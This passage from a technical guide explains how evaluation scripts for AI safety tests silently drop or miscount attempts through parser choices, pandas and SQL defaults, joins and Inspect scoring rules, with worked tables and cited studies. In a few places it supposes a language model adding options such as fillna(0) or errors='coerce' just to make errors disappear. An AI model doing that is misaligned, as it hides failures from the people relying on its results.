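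Output limits cause a third kind of parse failure. Evaluators usually cap output length in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. A grader that explains its reasoning before giving its verdict may reach the cap before the verdict. If it was writing JSON, the closing bracket will be missing too. A better parser can't recover a verdict that the grader never wrote, so the evaluator has to raise the limit and run the grader again.

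The following version of the loop keeps a row for every attempt, along with the raw text and a reason for any failure:

```python
rows = []
for a in attempts:
    text = a["grader_text"]
    row = {"run": a["run"], "item": a["item"],
           "repetition": a["repetition"],
           "raw_text": text, "verdict": None, "reason": None}
    if text is None:
        row["reason"] = "no grader output"
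    elif a["grader_stop_reason"] == "max_tokens":
        row["reason"] = "grader output cut off"
    else:
        try:
            verdict = json.loads(text)["verdict"]
            if verdict in {"harmful", "harmless"}:
                row["verdict"] = verdict
            else:
                row["reason"] = "unexpected verdict"
        except json.JSONDecodeError:
            row["reason"] = "invalid JSON"
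        except (KeyError, TypeError):
            row["reason"] = "no verdict field"
    rows.append(row)
```

The last line now runs for every attempt, so 400 attempts produce 400 rows. The analyst can count the values in the `reason` column to see what went wrong and how often. If the parser needs correcting, somebody can fix it and rerun it on the raw text without paying for new model calls. The evaluator still has to decide whether a parse failure should count against the model.

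### A strict parser that reported 0%

A parser can also keep every row and still hide the model's answers. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) trained a small language model to classify entries in security logs. For each entry, the model wrote a threat type, such as "SQL injection", and a severity, such as "high". They tested it on 50 entries and scored each output with two parsers.

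The strict parser searched for the field name `THREAT_TYPE`, as spelled in the training examples, but the model wrote "Threat Type". The parser ignored capitalization but required the underscore, so it found no threat types and reported an accuracy of 0%. A more flexible parser that accepted several spellings of the field name reported 76%, or 38 correct answers out of 50.

Both parsers could read the severity label because the model's "Severity" differed from the expected `SEVERITY` only in capitalization. Both gave a severity accuracy of 58%, as expected if the problem was the parser and not the model.

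The strict parser scored its failures as wrong answers instead of dropping them, so the denominator stayed at 50 and a row count would not have revealed the problem. If the script had dropped them, no rows would have been left to calculate a threat accuracy from, and the problem would have been obvious. The reported 0% was more misleading than a missing result. The reported accuracy for an earlier version of the system was 68%, so a researcher might have concluded that the new training had failed.

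The wrong score would also have distorted a comparison with a larger model. Claude Sonnet, which had no special training for the task, scored 88% with the flexible scoring method. The gap was 12 percentage points with that method, but it would have been 88 points with the strict parser's score for the small model.

Garware and Zisad attribute the whole difference between 0% and 76% to the field name, but the flexible parser also grouped detailed answers into broader categories, so that "SQL injection – union" counted as "SQL injection". Correcting the field name alone might have given a figure below 76%. The severity comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Garware and Zisad also did not measure how often the flexible parser accepted a wrong answer as right. The study clearly demonstrates the failure, but 50 outputs from one small model provide little evidence of how large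 it usually is.

Garware and Zisad recommend that, for any category with accuracy below 50%, evaluators state whether the model gave wrong answers, no answers, or answers the parser could not extract. This would help with other evaluations too, and a `reason` column makes it easy to report.

### Answer extraction in multiple-choice tests

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* that the way answers are extracted affects results even on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. They tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on several benchmarks, including MMLU-Redux, which has 5,700 questions from 57 subjects. They compared a set of search patterns with xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. Four people read a sample of 1,000 responses and recorded the answer given in each.

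The patterns worked much better with some prompts than with others. The table gives averages across the eight models on MMLU-Redux. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and a perfect score is 100.

| Instruction to the model | No pattern matched | Accuracy with patterns | Accuracy with xFinder | Agreement between patterns and people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Use a fixed answer format | 0.6% | 57.7% | 58.0% | 97.9 |
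| No instruction about format | 5.5% | 57.8% | 59.7% | 90.7 |
| Reason before answering | 8.2% | 57.6% | 60.3% | 84.3 |

Asking the models to reason, rather than answer in a fixed format, made almost no difference to accuracy when search patterns extracted the answers, but improved it by 2.3 percentage points when xFinder did. The patterns seem to have hidden the benefit because longer, freer answers were harder to match. On science and mathematics questions, the share of unmatched responses rose to 11.3% when the models reasoned first.

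Molfese and colleagues divided by the total number of questions, so an unmatched response counted as wrong. If a script had dropped those responses instead, the accuracy with reasoning would have been about 63% (57.6 ÷ 91.8), above xFinder's 60.3%. The same parse failures could therefore make the models look worse or better than they were, depending on whether one line of code counted them as wrong or dropped them.

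xFinder agreed with people more often than the patterns did, but it had a different weakness. It tended to choose an answer when people had concluded that the response contained no valid one. The researchers built a test of 1,000 responses in which the reasoning supported one answer and the final line gave another. The larger version of xFinder marked only 1.9% of them as invalid. When the researchers gave it text that did not commit to any answer, it sometimes solved the question itself. A parser like this reduces the number of parse failures partly by inventing answers, which leaves wrong values in the table where there should be a documented gap. Newer and larger models may do better, but a low failure rate isn't enough to show that a parser is accurate.

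### Labels that disappear when a file is reloaded

A script can extract every verdict correctly and lose some of them when it saves the table and opens it again. Suppose a monitor, a model that checks transcripts for suspicious behaviour, reads 400 transcripts. It labels 320 of them "None" and flags the other 80 with a description of the problem. The flagged rate is 80 ÷ 400, or 20%. One script saves these labels as a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns. A second script reads the file:

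```python
df = pd.read_csv("labels.csv")
df = df.dropna(subset=["label"])
print((df["label"] != "None").mean())
```

This prints 1.0, a flagged rate of 100%. The current pandas documentation lists "None" among the strings that `read_csv` interprets as missing by default. The first line turns 320 valid labels into empty cells, and the second line deletes those rows, leaving only the 80 flagged transcripts. Removing the second line wouldn't help, because pandas would normally treat an empty cell as different from "None" and count all 400 transcripts as flagged.

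A result of 100% might prompt somebody to investigate, but with more detailed labels, the wrong result could look believable. If 60 of the 80 flagged transcripts were labelled "Low" and 20 "High", the share labelled "High" would rise from 5% to 25%.

The result also depends on the version of pandas. Version 2.0.0 added "None" to the default list, according to pandas' *What's new in 2.0.0* (2023), so the same script and file would have given 20% with an earlier version. A language model that learned from older code could easily write a script that is correct only with those earlier versions.

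This change affected at least one real project. Buildstockbatch, a program for running building simulations, used "None" as a valid option, for example for a building without insulation. In *Exclude None from default_na_values list when reading csv files*, on GitHub, its developers changed how the program read its files. They also added a check that every value in an input file is on the list of permitted options. A similar check on the monitor's labels would have stopped the script as soon as it found an empty cell.

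The simplest solution is to choose a label that pandas won't misread, such as "no_flag". For an existing file, the analyst can replace the default list with one that treats only truly empty cells as missing:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("labels.csv", keep_default_na=False, na_values=[""])
```

The default list also contains "NA", "N/A" and "NULL", so these labels need the same care. A grader might write "N/A" to mean that a question did not apply, which is different from having no verdict.

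Loading a CSV file can also lose whole lines. If a script writes a model's response to the file without quotation marks around it, each comma in the response is read as the start of a new column. By default, pandas stops with an error when a line has too many columns. The option `on_bad_lines="skip"` drops these lines without an error or warning, so it may remove a detailed answer but keep a short refusal that has no commas. The `"warn"` setting also drops the lines but reports them.

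## Rows lost inside the table: missing values, filters, grouping and joins

Even when every attempt has reached the results table, a script usually has to clean, filter, group or merge the data before calculating a rate, and each of these operations can remove rows. The cause is often a default setting that doesn't appear in the code. These defaults differ between tools, so a script that a language model translates from pandas into SQL or R may keep different rows even though the code looks equivalent.

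### Dropping every row with an empty cell

By default, according to the pandas documentation, the `dropna` method removes every row with a missing value in any column, even a column the analysis never uses. Statisticians call an analysis of the remaining rows a complete-case analysis.

Suppose a model receives 400 harmful requests. It refuses 300, gives a harmless answer to 60 and gives a harmful answer to 40, so the harmful-response rate is 10%. The grader also fills in a column called `refusal_reason`, but only for refusals. A script tidies the table before it calculates the rate:

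```python
df = df.dropna()
print(df["harmful"].mean())
```

| | Before `dropna` | After `dropna` |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusals | 300 | 300 |
| Harmless answers | 60 | 0 |
| Harmful answers | 40 | 0 |
| Harmful-response rate | 10% | 0% |

The script deletes every harmful answer and prints 0.0. The 100 deleted rows were valid. Each had a response and a verdict, and the empty cell was correct because there was no refusal to explain.

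A column filled in only for harmful answers, such as `harm_type`, would have the opposite effect and give a rate of 100%. If the table had both columns, no row would be complete and the script would print `nan`, which an analyst would probably investigate.

`df.dropna(subset=["harmful"])` checks only the verdict column, so it keeps all 400 rows in this example. It still drops attempts that have no verdict, as in the comparison of models A and B.

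R's `na.omit` follows the same rule as `dropna`, and R's standard regression function, `lm`, applies it by default to the columns in the regression. SQL has no equivalent command, so the programmer has to name each column, for example with `WHERE harmful IS NOT NULL`. A reviewer can then at least see which columns the query checks for missing values.

### Numbers that the script cannot read

Some graders give a score instead of a label. Suppose a grader rates the severity of 400 responses from 0 to 10. It writes a plain number for 380 of them and "9/10" for the other 20. The plain numbers have a mean of 2, and 20 of them are 7 or higher. The script converts the column to numbers, then calculates the mean and the share of severe responses:

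```python
df["score"] = pd.to_numeric(df["score"], errors="coerce")
print(df["score"].mean())
print((df["score"] >= 7).mean())
```

| | Correct value | Script's value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean severity | 2.35 | 2.00 |
| Share scoring 7 or higher | 10% | 5% |

The option `errors="coerce"` turns each "9/10" into a missing value. The mean then skips these 20 responses and divides by 380. The last line divides by 400 but counts the same responses as less severe than 7, because comparing a missing number with 7 gives `False`. Both calculations make the model look safer.

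Without this option, `to_numeric` stops with an error at the first value it can't read. A language model might add the option just to get past that error. R's `as.numeric` also produces missing values, but it prints a warning. Among SQL databases, PostgreSQL stops with an error, while SQLite reads any number at the start of the text, so it converts "9/10" to 9 but "severe (9)" to 0. The row with the incorrect 0 stays in the table, and a search for missing values wouldn't find it.

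### Averages in pandas, SQL and R

SQL skips empty cells in an average, as pandas does, but R doesn't. The earlier column with a 1, a 0 and an empty cell gives these results:

| Tool | Code | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| pandas | `df["harmful"].mean()` | 0.5 |
| pandas | `df["harmful"].mean(skipna=False)` | NaN |
| SQLite | `SELECT AVG(harmful) FROM attempts` | 0.5 |
| R | `mean(df$harmful)` | NA |
| R | `mean(df$harmful, na.rm = TRUE)` | 0.5 |

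R's default is safer because the analyst can't get a percentage without deciding what to do about the empty cell. But the usual fix is to add `na.rm = TRUE`, and a model that automatically adds it removes this protection.

The `skipna=False` option now also works for means within groups, according to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)* (2026). With this option, a script that compares models could return a missing value as the mean for any model with an unscored attempt.

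### Why "not equal to error" gives different results

Filters also have to deal with missing values. Some software records a status only when something unusual happens. Suppose that of 400 attempts, 12 have the status "error", 20 have the status "retried" and the other 368 finished normally and have no status. The team wants to exclude the errors, so the script should keep 388 rows. In pandas, the filter would be:

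```python
df = df[df["status"] != "error"]
```

In SQL, it would be:

```sql
SELECT * FROM attempts WHERE status <> 'error';
```

Both lines ask for attempts whose status is not "error", but SQL keeps only 20 rows:

| Tool | Rows kept |
|---|---|
| pandas, default text column | 388 |
| pandas, column converted with `astype("string")` | 20 |
| SQL, `WHERE status <> 'error'` | 20 |
| R, `filter(df, status != "error")` from the dplyr package | 20 |
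| R, `df[df$status != "error", ]` | 388, but 368 of them have lost all their values |

SQL treats NULL as an unknown value, so comparing a NULL status with "error" gives an unknown result. `WHERE` drops the row because it keeps only rows where the condition is true. In R the comparison gives NA, and dplyr's `filter` also drops the row. R's square brackets instead return a row in which every cell is NA. The row count looks right, but a mean with `na.rm = TRUE` would use only the 20 retried attempts.

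pandas has two ways of marking missing text. Ordinary text columns use NaN, while an optional type available since version 1.0 uses a different marker, `pd.NA`, according to pandas. `NaN != "error"` is true, so the row stays. `pd.NA != "error"` is itself missing, and pandas treats a missing condition as false. A script could therefore lose 368 attempts because an earlier line changed the type of the column.

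According to the pandas guide to missing data, comparisons with NaN always return false. This is true of `==`, `<` and `>`, but `!=` returns true, so someone who relied on the guide would wrongly expect the pandas filter to drop the 368 rows.

The solution is to state what should happen to empty cells. In SQL, `WHERE status <> 'error' OR status IS NULL` keeps rows with an empty status. In pandas 3.1.0, the `filter` method can now select rows by a condition, and with `na="raise"` it stops if the condition is missing for any row (pandas, *What's new in 3.1.0 (October 22, 2026)*, 2026). That option doesn't help with an ordinary text column, because the comparison has already turned the empty cell into true or false.

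In SQL, a single NULL in an exclusion list can cause a bigger loss. A query that selects items `NOT IN` the list returns no rows, because any item might equal the unknown value. pandas' `isin` doesn't have this problem.

### Row limits left over from testing

A language model writing a script may load only part of a file at first, so that it can test the code quickly:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("attempts.csv", nrows=500)
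```

By default, `read_csv` reads the whole file, so this loss happens only if nobody removes the limit. Suppose the file has 400 attempts by model A followed by 400 by model B:

| | Rows in file | Rows read |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model A | 400 | 400 |
| Model B | 400 | 100 |

B's rate now covers only the first 100 items, which may all concern one type of harm, but both models still appear in the results, so nothing looks missing. The SQL equivalent is `LIMIT 500`. Without an `ORDER BY`, the database can return any 500 rows, and the result may change between runs.

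### Date windows that miss the last day

A date filter can lose data at its boundary, much like the strict inequality that removed 184 eyes from the clinical analysis. This script is meant to select attempts from November:

```python
df = df[(df["time"] >= "2026-11-01") & (df["time"] <= "2026-11-30")]
```

When pandas compares a column of times with "2026-11-30", it interprets the date as midnight at the start of that day. If the team ran its 400 attempts over the last three days of the month, the filter would drop more than a third of them:

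| Day | Attempts before | Attempts after |
|---|---:|---:|
| November 28 | 120 | 120 |
| November 29 | 130 | 130 |
| November 30 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 250 |

SQL's `BETWEEN '2026-11-01' AND '2026-11-30'` has the same problem when the column contains times as well as dates. However, pandas includes the whole last day if the times are the table's index and the script selects rows with `df.loc["2026-11-01":"2026-11-30"]`. The condition `< "2026-12-01"` avoids the problem, but the analyst still has to check whether the log uses local time or UTC. An attempt with no recorded time fails both comparisons, so pandas drops it.

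### Removing duplicates on too few columns

By default, pandas' `drop_duplicates` removes a row only if every column matches an earlier row, but scripts often compare only a few columns. If a script compares only the item column, it keeps one attempt per item and discards the rest, including other repetitions and other models' attempts. That loss is fairly easy to spot because a whole model may disappear from the table.

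Comparing the text of the responses is more dangerous:

```python
df = df.drop_duplicates(subset=["model", "response"])
```

This might look like a sensible way to remove attempts that the software logged twice. But models often refuse different requests in the same words. Suppose 200 of the 300 refusals in the earlier example read "I can't help with that." and all the other responses are unique. The script would keep one of the 200:

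| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusals | 300 | 101 |
| Harmless answers | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful answers | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful-response rate | 10% | 19.9% |

Merging identical refusals into one row makes the model look twice as harmful. pandas also treats empty cells as equal when it removes duplicates, so 12 API errors with no response would become one row. `SELECT DISTINCT` in SQL works similarly, since it compares only the selected columns.

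### Groups without a label

Safety evaluators often report a separate rate for each type of harm. In pandas, this takes one line:

```python
df.groupby("category")["harmful"].agg(["size", "sum", "mean"])
```

By default, `groupby` drops rows in which the group label is missing, according to pandas. Suppose 40 of the 400 items have no category, perhaps because the team added them late. The script would print only the first three rows of this table:

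| Category | Attempts | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical weapons | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Cyberattacks | 130 | 13 | 10% |
| Fraud | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| No label | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| All attempts | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Each printed rate is correct for its category. But the three categories add up to only 360 attempts, and the missing group has the highest rate. If the script calculates an overall rate from the grouped results, it gets 26 ÷ 360, or 7.2%.

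Practical Business Python's *Pandas Groupby Warning* has an example that groups $8 million of sales by region and customer segment. The segment is missing for $981,000 of the sales, so pandas' default of dropping rows with missing group keys would leave out about 12% of the total. It would also distort the comparison between regions, because all of the missing segments are in two of the three regions.

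Setting `dropna=False` keeps the unlabelled rows as a group. *PDEP-11* (Shadrach, 2023) proposed making this the default throughout pandas, including in functions such as `value_counts` and `pivot_table`. Shadrach argued that even an experienced user reading a typical `groupby` line would not realise that it drops rows. Another developer worried that the change would produce too many warnings, and Shadrach replied that pandas would warn only when the data contained a missing value and the programmer had not chosen an option. The change was planned for version 3.0, but that version's documentation still gives `dropna=True` as the default.

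Version 3.0 did change another default, which makes some losses harder to see. A column of pandas' categorical type stores a list of permitted categories, including any that have no rows. `groupby` used to show these empty categories, but now it omits them unless the script sets `observed=False`. If an earlier step lost every attempt about biological weapons, the table used to contain a row for that category with a size of 0, but now it has no such row.

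The choice of counting function can also hide missing values. pandas' *Group by* explains that `size` counts all the rows in a group, while `count` counts only the non-missing values. If model A has a row for each of its 400 attempts but 48 have no verdict, `size` gives 400 and `count` on the verdict column gives 352. A script that reports only `count` shows the correct denominator for the rate but not how many attempts are missing from it.

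SQL's `GROUP BY` normally puts rows with NULL labels in one group. Third Bit's *Coding*, a guide to writing and checking code with language models, warns that some databases drop them instead. It doesn't name any, and the SQL standard requires a group for NULLs, so the warning is probably wrong for the major databases. In R, dplyr's `group_by` also keeps missing labels, but the older functions `table` and `tapply` leave them out by default. A model that translates a dplyr script into pandas, whose `groupby` drops missing labels by default, can therefore lose rows that the original kept.

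Reshaping a table can remove rows in a similar way. Suppose a table has one row per item and one column for each of four repetitions, and the script uses `stack` to turn it into one row per attempt. The original version of `stack` could drop missing values that were already in the data. pandas 2.1.0 introduced a replacement, and its release notes, *What's new in 2.1.0 (Aug 30, 2023)* (2023), announced that it would become the only option in version 3.0. An old script run with an old version of pandas could still lose every attempt that has no verdict.

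### Inner joins and left joins

Results and metadata are often in separate tables. For example, one table might give the harmful-response rate for each run, and another the model version and settings. A script combines them by matching rows on a key, such as the run's identifier. An inner join drops rows without a match, as with the lost year that Yan and colleagues found. A left join keeps every row of the first table and leaves the new columns empty where there is no match.

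Suppose a team has five runs of 400 attempts each. Four have a harmful-response rate of 10% and the last has a rate of 30%. Nobody has added the last run to the metadata yet. The script combines the tables and averages the rates:

```python
merged = results.merge(metadata, on="run")
print(merged["harmful_rate"].mean())
```

| Run | Harmful-response rate | In metadata? | Inner join | Left join |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
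| 1 | 10% | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 10% | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 10% | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| 4 | 10% | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| 5 | 30% | No | Dropped | Kept |
| Mean | 14% | | 10% | 14% |

The script prints 10% because pandas `merge` performs an inner join by default, which drops the run that has no metadata. The result looks especially trustworthy because the four remaining runs agree perfectly. The lost run might be missing from the metadata because it is the newest. If it tested a new version of the model, the script has removed the only evidence that the new version is less safe.

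SQL's `JOIN` and R's `merge` are also inner joins by default. dplyr has separate `inner_join` and `left_join` functions, so the choice is at least visible in the code. *Validating a merge* adds that after an inner join, the analyst can't inspect the unmatched rows because they are no longer in the table. Third Bit recommends telling the language model what should happen to unmatched rows and asking it to explain which join it used.

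In this example, the script could get the right mean with `how="left"`, but a later line could still lose the run. Run 5 would have no model version, so grouping by version would drop it. In SQL, a filter on the metadata can have the same effect:

```sql
SELECT AVG(r.harmful_rate)
FROM results r
LEFT JOIN metadata m ON r.run = m.run
WHERE m.purpose <> 'debugging';
```

The left join keeps run 5 but leaves its `purpose` as NULL. The last line then drops the run, because comparing NULL with "debugging" gives NULL rather than true. The query returns 10% if the other four runs have a purpose other than "debugging", even though its author deliberately chose a left join.

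### Keys that look the same but don't match

A row can also disappear when its counterpart exists but the script doesn't recognise it. Leading zeros are a common cause. Suppose a log numbers its items "001" to "400", and a separate CSV file gives the category of each:

```python
items = pd.read_csv("items.csv")
items["item"] = items["item"].astype(str)
merged = attempts.merge(items, on="item")
```

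When pandas reads the CSV file, it takes "001" for a number and stores it as 1. If the script tried to match these numbers with the text in the log, pandas would stop with an error. The second line prevents the error by turning the numbers back into text, but it can't restore the zeros:

| Item in log | Item from CSV file | Result of inner join |
|---|---|---|
| "001" to "009" | "1" to "9" | 9 items dropped |
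| "010" to "099" | "10" to "99" | 90 items dropped |
| "100" to "400" | "100" to "400" | 301 items kept |

The join loses 99 of the 400 items, all from the start of the list. If the list is sorted by category, a whole type of harm could be missing. If no identifiers had matched, the analyst would have noticed the empty table.

Reading the column as text with `dtype={"item": str}` preserves the zeros. `dtype="category"` did too before pandas 3.1.0, but pandas now converts categories that look like numbers, which removes the zeros. A script that worked in September 2026 could lose these rows after an update.

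Extra spaces and inconsistent capitalization cause similar failures. For example, "model-b " with a space at the end doesn't match "model-b". If a provider renames a model halfway through a project, the later logs may also contain a name that the metadata lacks. An inner join then keeps the earlier runs and drops the later ones, so the model still appears in the results but with fewer attempts.

A script can also match on more columns than its author intended. If the script doesn't name a key, pandas joins on every column name the two tables share. Suppose both tables have an `item` column and a `category` column, and the team renamed the category "Hacking" to "Cyberattacks" in only one of them. An inner join requires both columns to match, so it drops every attempt in that category. R's `merge` also uses all the shared columns by default.

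Tools also differ in how they join rows with missing keys. SQL never matches one NULL with another, so an inner join drops attempts that have no identifier. pandas and R do match missing keys with each other, as the pandas documentation warns. If three attempts and two metadata rows have no item identifier, an inner join returns six rows for them in pandas or R, one for each combination, and none in SQL.

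### A join that loses rows without changing the total

A join that adds many rows is relatively easy to detect. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task with three files of hourly space-weather measurements that had no column names. pandas used the first row of measurements as column names, and a later merge produced a table 260 times too large without raising an error. The system's monitor detected the problem in a sample of 100 rows because the growth exceeded its fivefold limit.

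Losses and duplicates can also cancel out. In that case, neither a limit on growth nor a comparison of row totals will find them. Suppose 400 attempts, one for each item, go through an inner join with a table of categories. Twenty items are missing from that table. Another 20 appear twice, because somebody corrected their category by adding a new row without deleting the old one:

| Items | Rows before join | Rows after join | Harmful before | Harmful after |
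|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 360 with one category row | 360 | 360 | 29 | 29 |
| 20 with no category row | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 with two category rows | 20 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 40 | 31 |

The table has the 400 rows the team expected but only 380 distinct attempts, and the harmful-response rate falls from 10% to 7.75%. A left join would have kept the 20 unmatched attempts and produced 420 rows, which would have revealed the duplicates. But if the script then grouped the rows by category, pandas would drop the 20 attempts without a category, and the category totals would again add up to 400.

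## Deciding how a failed attempt should count

A script that keeps a row for every attempt still has to do something with the rows that have no verdict. The analyst can count a failed attempt as a failure by the model, exclude it and tell the reader, run it again, or ask a person to grade it. In pandas, a few characters are enough to change the rule:

```python
df["harmful"].mean()            # excludes attempts without a verdict
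df["harmful"].fillna(0).mean()  # counts them as harmless
df["harmful"].fillna(1).mean()  # counts them as harmful
```

If the team doesn't decide how a failed attempt should count, whoever writes the script will decide for it. A language model might add `fillna(0)` just to get rid of the empty cells.

### Whose failure it was

The right choice depends mainly on what failed: the evaluated model, the grader, or the machinery that runs the test.

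If the model refuses, returns an empty answer or ignores the requested format, that is usually a result and belongs in the denominator. Rerunning the attempt until the model gives a usable answer would replace a real result with a more convenient one.

If the grader failed, the response exists but has no verdict. The team can send the saved response to the grader again, perhaps with a higher output limit. It shouldn't rerun the evaluated model, because the new response may differ from the saved one. If the grader fails again, a person can grade the response. In the comparison of models A and B, that would mean reading at most 40 responses. That person should follow the grader's instructions without knowing which model wrote each response. They should also grade some responses that already have verdicts, to check that they and the grader apply the same standard.

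A failure in the evaluation setup, such as an API error or a bug in the scoring code, normally reveals nothing about the model. The team should fix the cause and run the attempt again, though retries can shift the results. Some cases are borderline. For example, an agent that fills its own disk and crashes has arguably failed the task.

### How Inspect classifies failures

Inspect builds a similar distinction into its scoring. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a scorer (the code that judges a sample) can return a verdict, raise an error, or return an "unscored" result. Only verdicts enter the denominator. The Institute's example of four samples, mentioned earlier for its accuracy of 0.5, works like this:

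| Sample | What happened | Value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Error during scoring | None | No |
| 4 | Grader's verdict unreadable | NaN | No |

The accuracy is 1/2. The Institute then considers a variation in which sample 3 fails earlier, while the model is still working on the task. If the `score_on_error` option is on and the scorer marks the unfinished work incorrect, sample 3 is counted in the denominator and the accuracy becomes 1/3. Sample 4 stays out of the denominator in both versions.

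UK AISI intends this option for evaluations in which a crash is a meaningful outcome, often a failure. A team can combine it with an error threshold, so that Inspect scores every failed sample but still marks the run as an error if, say, more than 10% of samples failed. In a safety evaluation, though, if an agent crashes halfway through a harmful task, a scorer that looks only for the finished product may record the attempt as harmless.

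Inspect handles unreadable output differently depending on whether it came from the evaluated model or the grader. If the evaluated model's answer doesn't match the expected pattern, the `pattern` scorer marks it incorrect and gives the reason `invalid_response_format`. If the grader's output is unreadable, the built-in graders return an unscored result with the reason `grader_failed`. Inspect also has standard reasons for refusals, empty answers and other scoring failures, and a table of results can include these reasons in a separate column. Giving a reason is optional, so scoring may have failed even if none is recorded.

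This is a sensible default, but the party whose text the software couldn't read is not always the one that made the mistake. Under Inspect's rule, the missing underscores that led Garware and Zisad's strict parser to report 0% accuracy would have counted as the model's error. The Institute advises evaluators to use extraction rules that match the format the task specifies. Evaluators could check for a mismatch by reading a few of the rejected answers.

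Inspect's built-in graders try to get a verdict only once. An unscored result doesn't trigger a retry, because Inspect doesn't treat it as an error. A scoring error can trigger a retry, but this may rerun the whole sample and generate a new response from the evaluated model. A team that wants to regrade the saved response therefore has to set that up separately.

Several details can mislead someone who reads only the totals. If a scorer returns nothing, the sample isn't counted as unscored. When an evaluation uses several scorers, one may succeed before another fails, so the same attempt can be in one score's denominator and missing from another's. Inspect has separate labels for a wrong answer and no answer, but by default it converts both to zero.

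### When averaging hides an unscored attempt

If a run tries each sample several times, Inspect by default averages the repetitions of each sample before it calculates the overall score, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics*. Inspect leaves unscored repetitions out of that average. In the document's example, a sample with one correct repetition and one unscored repetition averages 1.0, and Inspect reports one scored sample and no unscored samples.

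The gap can be much larger. Suppose a run tries 100 items four times each, and the grader returns one verdict and three unreadable outputs for every item. Inspect would report 100 scored samples and no unscored samples, although 300 of the 400 attempts have no verdict.

Averaging also gives an item with one verdict as much weight as an item with four:

| Item | Verdicts from four repetitions | Item's harmful-response rate |
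|---|---|---:|
| 1 | 1 harmful, 3 unscored | 100% |
| 2 | 4 harmless | 0% |
| Average of the two items | | 50% |

Only one of the five verdicts (20%) was harmful. Either figure could be right to report, depending on whether the team wants to weight items or attempts equally, but a single verdict determines half of the first figure's value.

The analyst can count the missing verdicts in the log, which keeps the original result of each repetition. Another option is Inspect's `frequency` metric, which works on individual repetitions and, with `normalize=False`, reports how many times each verdict occurred. In the run of 100 items, those counts would add up to 100 instead of the planned 400.

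### The case for a fixed denominator

Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. They counted refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and missing outputs as wrong. Their main argument is that a model could otherwise raise its accuracy by refusing to answer difficult questions. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right would score 90% if the script dropped the other 40, but 54% if it counted them as wrong. Counting them also means that all models are scored on the same questions.

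They did exclude 93 questions that had no usable official answer, for instance because the health ministry had withdrawn them. This didn't favour any model, because the exclusion depended on the question and not on the responses to it.

A fixed denominator can also reveal a failure that exclusion would hide. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) studied how test scores change with the date that software inserts into a model's instructions, and counted a response without a final answer as wrong. On 96 instruction-following prompts, one date from 2016 lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-20B from 61.5% to 45.9%, mainly because the share of responses that got stuck in a loop and never reached an answer rose from 29% to 46%. If the script had excluded those responses, accuracy would have fallen only from about 87% to 85%, nearly hiding the problem. The drop from 61.5% was not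 statistically significant, so it is better evidence about the scoring rule than about dates.

The argument about refusing difficult questions doesn't apply to server errors. A timeout isn't a response from the model, so counting it as wrong mostly penalises the model whose provider was less reliable that day.

Even for refusals, the rule can distort a comparison between two conditions. Xun and colleagues gave models 2,579 questions that came with images, then repeated the questions without the images. The difference in accuracy was meant to show how much the images helped. Without them, GPT-5 refused 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini refused 20.3%, often explaining that the figure was missing. The measured benefit of the images, in percentage points, depended heavily on how the researchers treated these refusals:

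| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as wrong | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Exclude | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| Assume the accuracy of a forced guess | 20.1 | 18.1 |

Xun and colleagues used the first treatment for their main results and described it as the most conservative. It is conservative about accuracy, but here it gives the largest estimate of the benefit of images, because the refusals lower only the score without images. Excluding the refused questions probably understates the benefit, since it removes questions for which the image mattered most. Judging from the published figures, GPT-5 mini got about two thirds of those questions right when it could see the image.

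For the third treatment, the researchers sent 746 refused questions back to the models and told them to guess. Both models got about 25% right, close to the 20% expected by chance, so the refusals did reflect a lack of knowledge. The researchers kept this rerun separate from the main results, which matters because the models had received different instructions.

### The case for exclusion

The best reason to exclude a parse failure is that it may be a fault in the measurement. Counting it as wrong would then lower the model's score because of a parser error, as happened with the 0% score. If a manual check shows that such failures are rare, excluding them also can't change the score much.

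Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) made such a check in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* They gave 53 models simple tasks such as adding or sorting lists of numbers. Their parser first looked for an answer in the requested format, then tried several other methods. The researchers reviewed 500 responses by hand and found that the parser had worked on 98.7% of them. They excluded unreadable responses when calculating accuracy. If the failure rate was 1.3% for every model, excluding these responses rather than counting them as wrong could raise a model's score by at most 1.3 percentage points.

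However, their findings about the failures better support counting them as wrong. In 47% of the failures, the model had given several contradictory answers. In 31%, the answer was buried in thousands of tokens, and in 22% the output was pathological, such as one character repeated endlessly. The researchers attribute these failures to the models and not the parser, yet they cite this as a reason to exclude them. A model that gives two contradictory answers to a sum hasn't solved it. The researchers were testing whether long reasoning makes models less accurate, so the exclusion is especially awkward because it removes some of the worst examples of long reasoning.

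The check was also too small to support conclusions about each model. Only 1.3% of the 500 responses, or six or seven, were failures, too few for a detailed breakdown of causes. Failures may also have been more common in some models than in others. Average instruction-following rates ranged from 47% for the smallest Llama model to more than 99% for several others. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their parsers could introduce bias. A team that plans to exclude parse failures should therefore check a sample from each model, and count a response as wrong if a careful human reader can't find an answer in it either.

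### One benchmark that used both rules

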